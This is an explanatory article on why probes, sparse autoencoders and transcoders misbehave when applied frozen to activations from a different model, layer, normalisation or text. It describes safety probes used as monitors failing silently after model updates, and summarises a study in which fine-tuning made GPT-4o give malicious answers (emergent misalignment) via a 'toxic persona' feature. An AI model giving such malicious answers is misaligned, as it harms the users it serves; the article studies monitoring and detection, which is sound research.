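# Applying probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders to activations they were not trained on

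## What does it mean to use an interpretability tool away from where it was trained?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. In language models, researchers study activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each place in the network for each token (a word or piece of a word). People can't read meaning directly from these numbers, so researchers train small auxiliary models to interpret them. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property from an activation, such as whether a statement is false. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to approximate the output of one component of the network.

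Researchers fit each of these tools to activations from one model, taken at one place in the model, scaled in one way and produced by one kind of text. These four conditions are the tool's source setting. Researchers often then apply the tool in a target setting, which differs in at least one of these conditions. They usually apply it frozen, with none of its parameters changed. The tool will nearly always run, because it only needs a vector of the right length, but its output may not mean the same thing as it did in the source setting.

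### Where activations come from

A transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the vector they receive:

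x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x_pre is the vector entering the layer and x_next is the one entering the layer after it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel between all the layers. It also points out that the stream has no preferred axes, since rotating every matrix that interacts with it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 300th number in an activation therefore has meaning only in relation to the weights around it, and the same is true of a tool that relies on that number.

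A hook point is the place where software copies activations out of the network. Each layer has several. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024), a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses three per layer: the outputs of the attention heads before their final linear map, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP has added to it.

Normalisation layers can make it unclear which vector a hook point refers to, or change the values recorded there. Most transformers rescale a vector before attention or the MLP works on it. The common RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Gemma 2 has an RMSNorm at the start and another at the end of every attention and MLP block, so "the MLP output at layer 12" could refer to the vector before or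 after the final norm. Lieberum and colleagues used the one after it. Programmers can also fold the learned gain into the next weight matrix, which changes the values at some hook points without changing the model's predictions.

### The three tools

A linear probe computes a single score from an activation x:

score = w·x + b

The vector w holds one weight per entry of x, and b is a constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects labelled activations, for example from true and false statements, and fits w and b, usually by logistic regression, so that the positive examples score above the negative ones. The trained probe flags any activation whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it.

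SAEs need no labels. Their motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise: a model stores far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, each as a direction, and gets away with it because only a few are active on any given input. An SAE looks for those directions with an encoder and a decoder:

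f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each entry of f(x) is the strength of one latent, and most entries should be zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their strengths, and training pushes x̂ towards x.

The function σ decides which latents count as active, and it varies among released SAEs. ReLU, the earliest choice, sets negative values to zero. It requires a penalty on the sum of the strengths, the L1 penalty, which causes what Rajamanoharan and colleagues call shrinkage. In their toy case with one latent and a penalty weight of 1, the best the SAE can do is output 1/2 when the right answer is 1. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ, leaves values above θ unchanged and sets those below it to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.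 *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that TopK sets the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE will therefore report about k active latents on any activation, including one from the wrong model, while the count from a JumpReLU or ReLU SAE can vary.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed, x is the input to an MLP and the training loss is

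‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, z(x) its latent strengths and λ the weight of the sparsity penalty. The attraction is that a transcoder can stand in for the MLP when researchers trace how one latent influences another. The direct influence of latent i in an early layer on latent j in a later one is the strength of i times the dot product of i's decoder vector with j's encoder vector. That dot product depends only on weights, so it holds for every input. The price is a second dependence. An SAE describes a state of the network; a transcoder copies a computation, and further training can change the computation as well as the activations that feed it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the follow-up release for the Gemma 3 models, also train skip transcoders, which add a plain linear term W_skip x to the output so that the dictionary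 need not account for the parts of the MLP that behave linearly.

### How researchers score them

For a dictionary, L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures what the reconstruction misses:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean, and values above 1 are possible. Some works, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), instead report explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

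FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, though the model may be indifferent to some and sensitive to others. To find out, researchers splice: during a forward pass they replace the activation with the reconstruction (for a transcoder, the MLP's output with the transcoder's) and measure the model's cross-entropy loss, its average penalty for predicting the next token badly. Loss recovered puts the result on a scale:

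loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_intact) / (L_zero − L_intact)

L_zero is the loss after setting the activation to zero, which scores 0%; leaving it intact scores 100%. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.5, zeroing raises it to 10.5 and splicing raises it to 2.9. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%. A rise of 0.4 in loss is large, but it still scores 95% because zeroing damages the model so much more. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to report the rise itself, which they call delta loss. They found that at roughly equal FVU, SAEs on the residual stream raise the model's loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, probably because everything the earlier layers have computed must pass through the stream. *SAEBench* (2025) treats good scores on sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for a useful SAE, since neither score tests whether the latents mean anything.

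One measure of a probe is AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For a probe used as an alarm, recall at a fixed false-positive rate matters more. If the rate is 1%, the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless examples score above it, and recall is the share of harmful examples that do. If every score rises by the same amount in a new setting, AUC stays the same because the ranking does, but a threshold carried over from the source setting produces more false alarms than planned.

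### Four coordinates and four ordinary mistakes

The source setting of an SAE is usually recorded somewhere, but each of its four coordinates is easy to get wrong. *Training SAEs*, a tutorial for the open-source library SAELens, includes a sample configuration that specifies all four: the model (a one-layer network trained on children's stories), the hook point (the MLP output of layer 0), a rule for normalising activations, and the text (the same stories, in sequences of 256 tokens).

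A tool can be used on a different model from the one it was trained on. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers SAEs for Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model, which means it has only been pretrained. Most people who want to study Qwen3-8B want the chat model, which was trained further to follow instructions. Activations have the same width in both models, so the SAEs load and run on either.

A user can easily choose a hook point that is off by one layer. The release notes of *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a set for an open reasoning model, specify that the SAE for layer L takes entry L + 1 in the list of hidden states that Hugging Face returns, because the list begins with the token embeddings. A user who takes entry L gets a valid vector of 4,096 numbers, but from one layer too early.

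Normalisation can go wrong even if the user changes no settings. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that the default loading function in TransformerLens, a companion library, processes activations in a way that "may break your SAE", because most SAEs are trained on raw activations. This older loader folds LayerNorm and centres the weights by default. The version 3 interface returns raw activations unless the user asks otherwise, so upgrading the library can change this setting. SAEs also differ in the inputs they need. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), OpenAI's SAEs for the small model GPT-2 require the user to subtract each vector's mean and normalise it. Gemma Scope's SAEs accept raw vectors because Lieberum and colleagues divided activations by a constant during training, then multiplied the thresholds and biases by that constant afterwards.

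The same authors trained almost all their SAEs on pretraining-style documents and left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence. A researcher who uses one of these SAEs to encode every position of a chat transcript, including the start marker, is applying it to tokens that its training data did not contain.

In practice, the conditions a tool was trained under tend to change together. Someone who switches from a base model to its chat version usually also switches from documents to conversations, so either change could explain a drop in the tool's quality.

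### Why researchers reuse tools anyway

The obvious reason to reuse a tool, at least a dictionary, is that training a new one takes a lot of compute. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Producing it took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. McDougall and colleagues still describe full suites as expensive compared with probing. Few academic groups could train a suite like this for a model that interests them, but they can download an existing SAE for free.

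The dictionaries available to download have mostly been trained on base models. Gemma Scope covers the chat version of only one Gemma 2 model, at three of its 42 layers, and six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. This is changing. Gemma Scope 2 includes a chat-model counterpart for every dictionary, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs directly on the chat versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that these better represent real deployment. But developers keep releasing new models. The public catalogue Neuronpedia has separate entries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, and for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen 3.5. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model on their own data also creates a model that no existing dictionary was trained on.

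Fitting a probe takes little compute, so saving compute is a weaker reason to reuse one. But the labels may be expensive, and a probe already used as a monitor stays in place when the model it monitors is updated, unless someone decides to retrain it.

Researchers also have a scientific reason to reuse a tool, even when they could easily train a new one. To compare a model before and after a change, they want to use the same tool on both versions. Two separately trained SAEs have different dictionaries, and their latents do not match one to one.

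### OpenAI's persona study

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made this kind of comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier work had found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

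Researchers trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, on the residual stream at the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The training text was 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. They then applied the frozen SAE to chat conversations in post-trained versions of GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or bad code. The hook point was the same, but the model and the text were both different. They chose to train the SAE on the base model and pretraining text because they hypothesised that the representations behind the effect of this fine-tuning form during pretraining.

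For each latent, they computed the average strength over 44 test prompts in the original and the fine-tuned model, then ranked the latents by how much this average had risen. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, and selected the ten that controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly. They named the strongest "toxic persona" because the texts that activate it most feature morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Across the advice and code datasets, the size of its rise also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one. In models fine-tuned on mixed data, it rose when as little as 5% of the examples were bad, even though the behavioural test still measured 0% misalignment.

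The steering results are the strongest evidence here because they test directions from the base model's dictionary inside the target models themselves. They apply only to the ten latents that passed, and they cannot reveal a direction that post-training created and the dictionary lacks, because such a direction would never have been ranked.

Wang and colleagues expected the method to work because their fine-tuning was brief and so should leave the model's representations substantially similar. They suggest that longer training might call for other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several models jointly. But their SAE was trained on the base model, and the brevity of the fine-tuning is no evidence that the SAE still works after the much larger change from that model to the post-trained GPT-4o.

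## Why does a mismatch cause errors, and why are they easy to miss?

A frozen tool takes dot products between an activation and a set of weight vectors, adds constants and compares the results with thresholds. The weights, constants and thresholds were fitted to the source setting during training and stay fixed afterwards, so the tool's errors in a target setting depend on how the activations there differ.

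Suppose a token produces the activation x in the source setting and x′ in the target setting. Four simple changes are:

- **Shift:** x′ = x + c, with the same vector c added for every token.
- **Scaling:** x′ = s·x, where s is a positive number.
- **Rotation:** x′ = Rx, which turns every activation about the origin and keeps its length.
- **New content:** x′ = x + a·n, where n is a direction that source activations hardly used and the amount a varies from token to token.

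Real updates mix these changes, but the effects are easier to work out one at a time.

### Shift and scaling in a probe

A probe's score is w·x + b, so adding the same vector c to every activation changes every score by w·c. Suppose a probe's scores follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on harmless prompts and N(2,1) on harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false positives and a recall of about 37%. If a shift lowers every score by 0.5, recall falls to about 20%, but AUC stays at 0.92 because the prompts are still ranked in the same order.

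Scaling the activations by s changes the score to s(w·x) + b. The ranking again stays the same, but the scores spread out and, unless b is 0, also shift. If b is 0, multiplying activations by 1.2 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.6%. If b is −3 and the original scores are the same, the rate rises to 7.5%.

| Change (threshold fixed at 2.33) | False positives | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
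| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Every score down by 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Every score up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| Activations × 1.2, b = 0 | 2.6% | 52% | 0.92 |
| Classes rotated by 30° | 1.0% | 28% | 0.89 |

Real updates can cause worse errors than this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained a probe for harmful prompts on the base version of Mistral-7B and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On the instruction-tuned version, the frozen probe flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, up from 1.01% on the base version, while its AUC fell by only 0.006.

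They also tested how much of the damage a shift in the scores and a change in their spread can explain. For each pair of models, they took the scores of harmless prompts before the update, then shifted and rescaled them to match the mean and standard deviation after it. In 90% of 63 combinations of model pair and layer, this reproduced the actual change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Shifting the scores without rescaling them did so in 73%. In the 22 combinations where the actual rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the shares were 77% and 41%. So both the shift and the change in spread matter, and in some cases the shape of the distribution changes too. The calculation needs the scores from after the update, so it can't predict the change in advance.

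### Rotation in a probe

Rotation can damage the ranking itself. To see by how much, let d′ be the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, divided by their common standard deviation σ. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the link to AUC. Draw one harmful and one harmless score at random. If both classes are normal, the difference between the two scores is normal as well, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ, because the variances add. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

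AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For d′ = 2 this gives 0.92.

Suppose the activations of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, both clouds are the same size, and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from w. The distance between the centres along w is then multiplied by cos θ. Because a round cloud has the same spread in every direction, σ does not change, so the frozen probe's d′ is also multiplied by cos θ. A 30° turn leaves 87% of d′, so a d′ of 2 falls to 1.73 and AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89. Even after a 60° turn, AUC is 0.76.

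Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the target activations vary little along w, the probe can keep more than cos θ; if they vary a lot, it keeps less. Tsatsos treats the formula as a reference point and found that probes kept more than it predicts on distilled models. Real activations are also not centred on the origin, so a rotation usually shifts the average score too.

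The distinction matters because refitting the threshold can correct a shift in the scores but can't restore lost separation. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) showed this on constructed scores. A pure shift cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550 without changing AUC, and refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. Weakening the signal relative to the noise changed AUC by up to 0.13, and refitting the threshold recovered only 17–37% of the lost accuracy.

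### Movement that a probe cannot detect

Moving an activation perpendicular to a linear probe's weight vector w doesn't change the probe's score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the probe-invisible subspace as the directions that every probe in a set gives zero weight. For four probes on a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, this subspace has at least 4,092 dimensions.

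This makes probes more robust than one might expect, because most of a random change doesn't affect the probe's score. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012 with w. But a large enough change can cause errors even if only a small part of it is along w. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data and found that the average harmless activation moved by 51 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of an individual entry. The move had a cosine of only 0.04 with w, but this was still about 2 units along w. Scores rose, which increased recall at the frozen threshold by 27 percentage points. The same amount of training on general instructions moved the average by 29 units at a cosine of −0.001, and recall rose by only 4 points.

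New content in the activations adds a·(w·n) to the probe's score, where a is the content's strength, n is its direction and w is the probe's weight vector. This term is zero if n is perpendicular to w. If chat training adds a new representation of harmful requests in such a direction, a probe from the base model cannot respond to it, however strong it is.

### Shift and scaling in a dictionary

SAEs and transcoders have thousands of thresholds instead of one. Latent i first computes

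p_i = e_i·x + b_i

where e_i is its row of the encoder matrix and b_i its encoder bias. ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK then decides from p_i whether the latent is active. The encoder bias is often negative, in which case it sets how strong the dot product must be before the latent activates. The decoder bias b_dec does a different job: the SAE adds it to every reconstruction, so it carries much of what the source activations have in common, above all their mean.

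A constant shift c in the activations changes each latent's pre-activation p_i by e_i·c on every token. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1.0 and its pre-activation is usually 0.8 on ordinary text. If e_i·c is 0.3, the pre-activation rises to 1.1, and the latent activates on almost every token, including text unrelated to its label. If no latent responds to the shift, the reconstruction stays the same while the activation moves by c. FVU then rises by the squared length of c divided by the variance of the activations, provided the SAE's errors averaged zero before the shift. For example, a shift whose squared length is a tenth of the variance raises FVU from 0.20 to 0.30.

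Scaling an activation causes errors because the biases and thresholds do not scale with it. For example, a ReLU latent with b_i = −1.1 is off on a token where e_i·x is 1.0, because its pre-activation is −0.1. Multiplying the activation by 1.2 raises the pre-activation to 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1, which switches the latent on. On a token where e_i·x is 2.0, the same scaling raises the latent's strength from 0.9 to 1.3, a 44% increase from a 20% change in scale. A JumpReLU latent with no bias and a threshold of 1.0 jumps from 0 to 1.08 when its input grows from 0.9 to 1.08. Shrinking activations does the reverse and switches weak latents off.

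This matters even if only a few latents are near their thresholds. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 50, L0 rises to about 66 if just 0.1% of the inactive latents cross their thresholds.

In a TopK SAE, L0 stays at k, so it doesn't reveal the mismatch. But the set of active latents can change, because scaling the input changes e·x and leaves the biases fixed. Suppose latent A has e·x = 3.0 and a bias of −1.0, and latent B has 2.4 and −0.3. Before scaling, B ranks higher, at 2.1 against 2.0. After the input is multiplied by 1.2, A ranks higher, at 2.60 against 2.58. If only one place is left in the top k, the SAE replaces B's concept with A's.

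Even if every latent scaled perfectly, the decoder bias would be too small. The target activation contains 1.2 times the common part, but the SAE adds it only once, which leaves an error of 0.2·b_dec on every token. If the squared length of b_dec is nine times the variance of the source activations, this error alone adds 0.25 to FVU (0.04 × 9 / 1.44).

A transcoder's encoder has all of these weaknesses. The transcoder's decoder bias represents the MLP's average output rather than the average activation, and the transcoder can also fail when fine-tuning has changed the MLP it imitates.

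### Rotation and new content in a dictionary

A rotation that would barely affect a probe can switch a latent off. Suppose a concept has strength 1.1 along a latent's direction and the latent's threshold is 1.0. After a 30° rotation, the encoder picks up only 1.1 × cos 30° = 0.95, so the latent outputs zero. A stronger concept still activates the latent, but the decoder writes it along the old direction. For a concept of strength 3, the best reconstruction along that direction has length 2.6. This leaves an error of length 1.5, and the squared error is 25% of the concept's squared length. The part that the latent misses is still in the encoder's input, and may activate other latents that respond to directions it lies along.

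An SAE reconstructs new content poorly because it learned no latent for that direction and can use only a few latents at a time. Without that limit, some combination of decoder directions could usually produce almost any vector, since a dictionary usually has several times more latents than the activation has dimensions. If the new content is too weak to push any latent over its threshold, the SAE leaves it out, and it becomes part of the reconstruction error. If it is strong enough, the SAE approximates it with the nearest latents.

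Suppose new content lies along a direction n that has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two latents, whose own directions are perpendicular. New content of strength 3 raises both latents to 1.8, above a threshold of 1.0. Together they reproduce 72% of its squared length (0.36 + 0.36), so the reconstruction score looks fairly good. A researcher reading the latents would conclude that the model is representing two familiar concepts, when it is using one that the dictionary lacks. In a TopK SAE, the two latents also displace two others from the k that are kept.

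SAEs fail to reconstruct part of the activation even in their source setting. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. A high FVU in the target setting is therefore hard to interpret without the FVU in the source setting, and a larger dictionary may not help.

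### Tokens with outlier norms

A few tokens can distort all of these calculations. In most language models, the activation at the first position, usually a special token marking the start of the text, is far longer than the rest. Activations at some delimiters, such as line breaks, are also far longer. The extra length comes from a few entries with huge, nearly constant values, always at the same places in the vector. Earlier work summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls them massive activations. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they emerge mainly in the feed-forward network of one layer, which can make the token's activation hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others.

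The model uses these tokens to absorb spare attention. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to look up still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the start token, which researchers call an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how massive activations make this possible. Normalisation divides the vector by its overall size, which comes mostly from a few huge entries, so the other entries shrink to almost nothing. The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the text, and a head can learn to direct spare attention to it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) finds that in GPT-2 the share of attention going to the start token rises after the early layers and stays high.

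The problem is worse in some models than in others. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites methods that shrink massive activations with little or no harm to language modelling, such as adding gates to attention or normalising its queries and keys.

Outlier tokens can cause large errors in a frozen SAE because a small relative change in their activations is large in absolute terms. If ordinary activations have length 1 and the start token's activation has length 100, a 10% change at the start token is ten times as long as an ordinary activation. An SAE whose training data left out start tokens was not trained to reconstruct them. Outlier tokens take up a lot of capacity even in the source setting. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on these tokens a TopK SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for features tied to the dominant direction.

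Outlier tokens also distort averages. If one token in every 1,000 is an outlier of this size, it supplies about 91% of the total squared length. An SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses half the variance of every other token would still score an FVU of about 0.05. An SAE that fails only on the outlier would score badly enough to look useless.

Splicing can then spread a single bad reconstruction through the text. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that early tokens are visible to every later position, so a faulty start token feeds into the computation at all of those positions. Suppose a head normally gives the start token 60% of its attention and splits the other 40% among ordinary tokens. If the reconstruction loses the huge entries, the start token's share might drop to 10%. The ordinary tokens then get 90%, so the head passes on 2.25 times as much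 of their content at every later position where this happens. By contrast, a reconstruction with the right direction but the wrong length may do little harm in attention, because normalisation removes the length, even though its squared error is enormous.

Probes are also affected if they average activations over a whole prompt. In a prompt of 20 tokens, a start-token activation with norm 100 contributes a vector of norm 5 to the average, more than all the ordinary tokens combined. If an update changes that activation by 10%, the average moves by 0.5, and the part of that change along w shifts the score. Scores shift more for shorter prompts, so in this case even the ranking of prompts can become less accurate.

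### Why nothing looks wrong

None of these failures produces an error message. A probe still returns an ordinary-looking score. An SAE still returns a list of latents with their labels from the source setting, and nothing in the list shows that a latent now responds to something else.

The model's behaviour may not reveal the mismatch either. If a model applies RMSNorm before every layer and before the final output, multiplying everything that the embeddings and layers write into the residual stream by 1.2 leaves its predictions unchanged, because normalisation divides the factor out. But an SAE on the raw stream would receive activations 20% longer than those it was trained on. Lee and Kondor prove a more general result for the final layer. Under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs have final activations related by an invertible affine map, which can combine shifts, rotations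 and stretches. A frozen probe could therefore fail on a new model that matches the old one on every behavioural test.

Measures of overall similarity can also be misleading, because they average over many directions while a probe uses only one. When Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, centred kernel alignment (a similarity score with a maximum of 1) was at least 0.993 at every layer they examined, yet the frozen probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

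A probe's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier uses. Its accuracy dropped to 52%, near chance, while its average confidence only fell from 0.85 to 0.73. The noise flipped the sign of many scores without bringing them closer to zero, and a logistic classifier reports high confidence whenever a score is far from zero. But the noise was much larger than the paper suggests. The paper equates a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about 1°, but noise of 0.02 in each of 896 entries has a total length of about 0.6, enough to turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can remain confident when its accuracy falls to chance, but it does little to show that tiny updates cause such a drop.

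An SAE's FVU and loss recovered would expose many of these faults, but only if someone computes them on the target activations. Finding faults in a probe requires testing it on labeled examples. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studies frozen probes on compressed and fine-tuned models and calls the failure "invisible without remeasurement".

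## What goes wrong when the hook point or the normalisation differs?

Even with the right model and text, a researcher may take activations from the wrong place in the network, or may load the model through a library that rewrites its weights and so changes the activations at the right place. These mistakes are easy to make because layer numbering and library defaults vary between releases. They are easier to fix than the effects of fine-tuning, because the correct activations exist and the researcher only has to find them.

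### Before or after the layer

A residual-stream tool reads the stream between layers, so "layer 6" can mean the stream entering or leaving layer 6. Neuronpedia has a GPT-2 SAE listed under layer 6 that uses the stream entering the layer (`blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`). The residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope use the stream leaving the layer they are named after. Someone who applies one convention to an SAE that follows the other will be off by one layer.

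The same vector also has different names in different libraries. For a model with 32 layers, counted from 0:

| Vector | Older TransformerLens name | TransformerLens 3 name | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering layer 6 | `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.6.hook_in` | `hidden_states[6]` |
| Stream leaving layer 6 | `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.6.hook_out` | `hidden_states[7]` |
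| Stream leaving layer 31, the last | `blocks.31.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.31.hook_out` | Often missing (see below) |

The same hook name can also refer to different vectors in different models. According to the TransformerLens documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, several older names, such as `blocks.6.hook_attn_in`, give the stream before normalisation in most models but the stream after attention in post-norm models such as OLMo 2.

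### The last entry of `hidden_states`

Tsatsos checked the source code for Hugging Face's Qwen2 and Llama models and found that the last entry in the `hidden_states` list is the last layer's output after the model's final RMSNorm. Every entry between the first and the last is the raw residual stream after a layer. Code that treats every entry alike will therefore mix one normalised vector in with the raw ones.

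Raw and normalised activations can differ greatly in length. In a model of width 4,096, RMSNorm gives every vector a length of 64 before it applies the gain. If the raw activation has length 640, a tool trained on raw activations but given normalised ones receives a vector about a tenth of the expected length, with each entry scaled by its own gain, and most latents of a JumpReLU SAE would probably switch off.

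*OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* includes an SAE for layer 31, the model's last. According to the release notes, the training data came directly from the layer outputs, and the output of layer L is equivalent to entry L + 1 of `hidden_states`. The example code therefore passes entry 32 to the layer 31 SAE. If the OLMo 3 code follows the same convention as Qwen2 and Llama, that entry is normalised, unlike the training data. The notes also mention a small test in which 256 real activations from this layer gave finite reconstructions, but a mismatched SAE would pass that test too.

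Only one run in Tsatsos's experiments used the last layer. The damage was limited because he extracted activations from the base model and its successors in the same way, so the probe received the same kind of vector from each.

### Moving a frozen tool between layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so one might expect a tool to work nearly as well one layer away from where it was trained.

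Some of the oldest evidence comes from the logit lens, a 2020 method that uses a frozen tool at the wrong hook point. It takes the matrix that a model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each vocabulary token, and applies it unchanged to earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but fails for several other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction at most layers differed from the model's final average prediction by about 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between two Pythia models of very different sizes. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token.

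Their replacement, the tuned lens, fits a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix and a constant vector that convert the layer's activations into the form the final layer uses. The team then applied each translator to other layers of Pythia 12B and measured the transfer penalty, which is the rise in cross-entropy loss from using a translator on a layer it wasn't fitted to. Penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers. They were higher when the two layers' covariance matrices, which record how the entries of an activation vary together, were less alike (Spearman correlation −0.78).

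Two outlier dimensions with very high variance appear in the residual stream early in the network. The penalty was also larger when translators fitted to layers with these dimensions were applied to layers without them than the other way round.

These results are encouraging for adjacent layers, but a tuned lens predicts the next token from the whole activation, so a low penalty doesn't show that a probe for one concept, or a latent with its own threshold, would still work after the same change of layer.

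*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) measured the similarity of adjacent layers by subtracting each layer's mean activation and computing the cosine between the same token's activations at neighbouring layers. The average cosine rose with model size across the Pythia models, so being off by one layer may matter less in larger models. But even a high cosine leaves room for error, since at 0.95 about 10% of the later activation's squared length is still perpendicular to the earlier activation.

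They also found that activation norms grow with depth, which adds a scaling error. If the norm grew by 5% per layer, it would be 63% larger ten layers later.

The most direct test on SAEs is in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti et al., 2024). The team trained a JumpReLU SAE on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, then used each frozen SAE to reconstruct the activations at every layer and measured the loss recovered. SAEs transferred partially to adjacent layers, and did better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. The team concluded that this transfer may not be reliable enough for downstream use.

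A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that the stream is a running sum. A later SAE already represents much of what was in the stream one layer earlier, whereas an earlier SAE has no latents for what the next layer adds. Belrose and colleagues saw the opposite asymmetry around the outlier dimensions, so later tools do not always transfer better to earlier layers than the reverse.

SAEs transferred much better between layers 5 and 6 than between the other pairs of layers. Each layer's frozen SAE recovered almost as much loss on the other layer as that layer's own SAE did. Someone who tested an off-by-one layer error only on this pair would conclude that the error was harmless.

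### Further training on the new layer

The same team also trained SAEs further after moving them. They initialised each new SAE with the weights of a neighbour, continued training on the new layer, and scored how much of the gap this closed:

gap closed = (further-trained − frozen neighbour) / (trained from scratch − frozen neighbour)

Each term is the loss recovered on the new layer. A score of 0 means no improvement over the neighbouring layer's SAE applied without further training, and a score of 1 means the same loss recovered as an SAE trained from scratch.

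After 100 million tokens, a tenth of the data used to train from scratch, SAEs initialised from the previous layer scored between 0.86 and 1.00 at ten of the 11 layers and 0.44 at layer 6. At layer 6, the frozen SAE was already nearly as good as the layer's own, so there was little room for improvement. The score measures the benefit of further training and doesn't measure how well the frozen SAE worked.

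An SAE can also reconstruct the new layer's activations well without having adapted its latents to that layer. Ghilardi and colleagues found that many latents, particularly the most interpretable ones, kept the meaning they had in the neighbour's SAE. They warn that this may keep the SAE from learning latents specific to the new layer.

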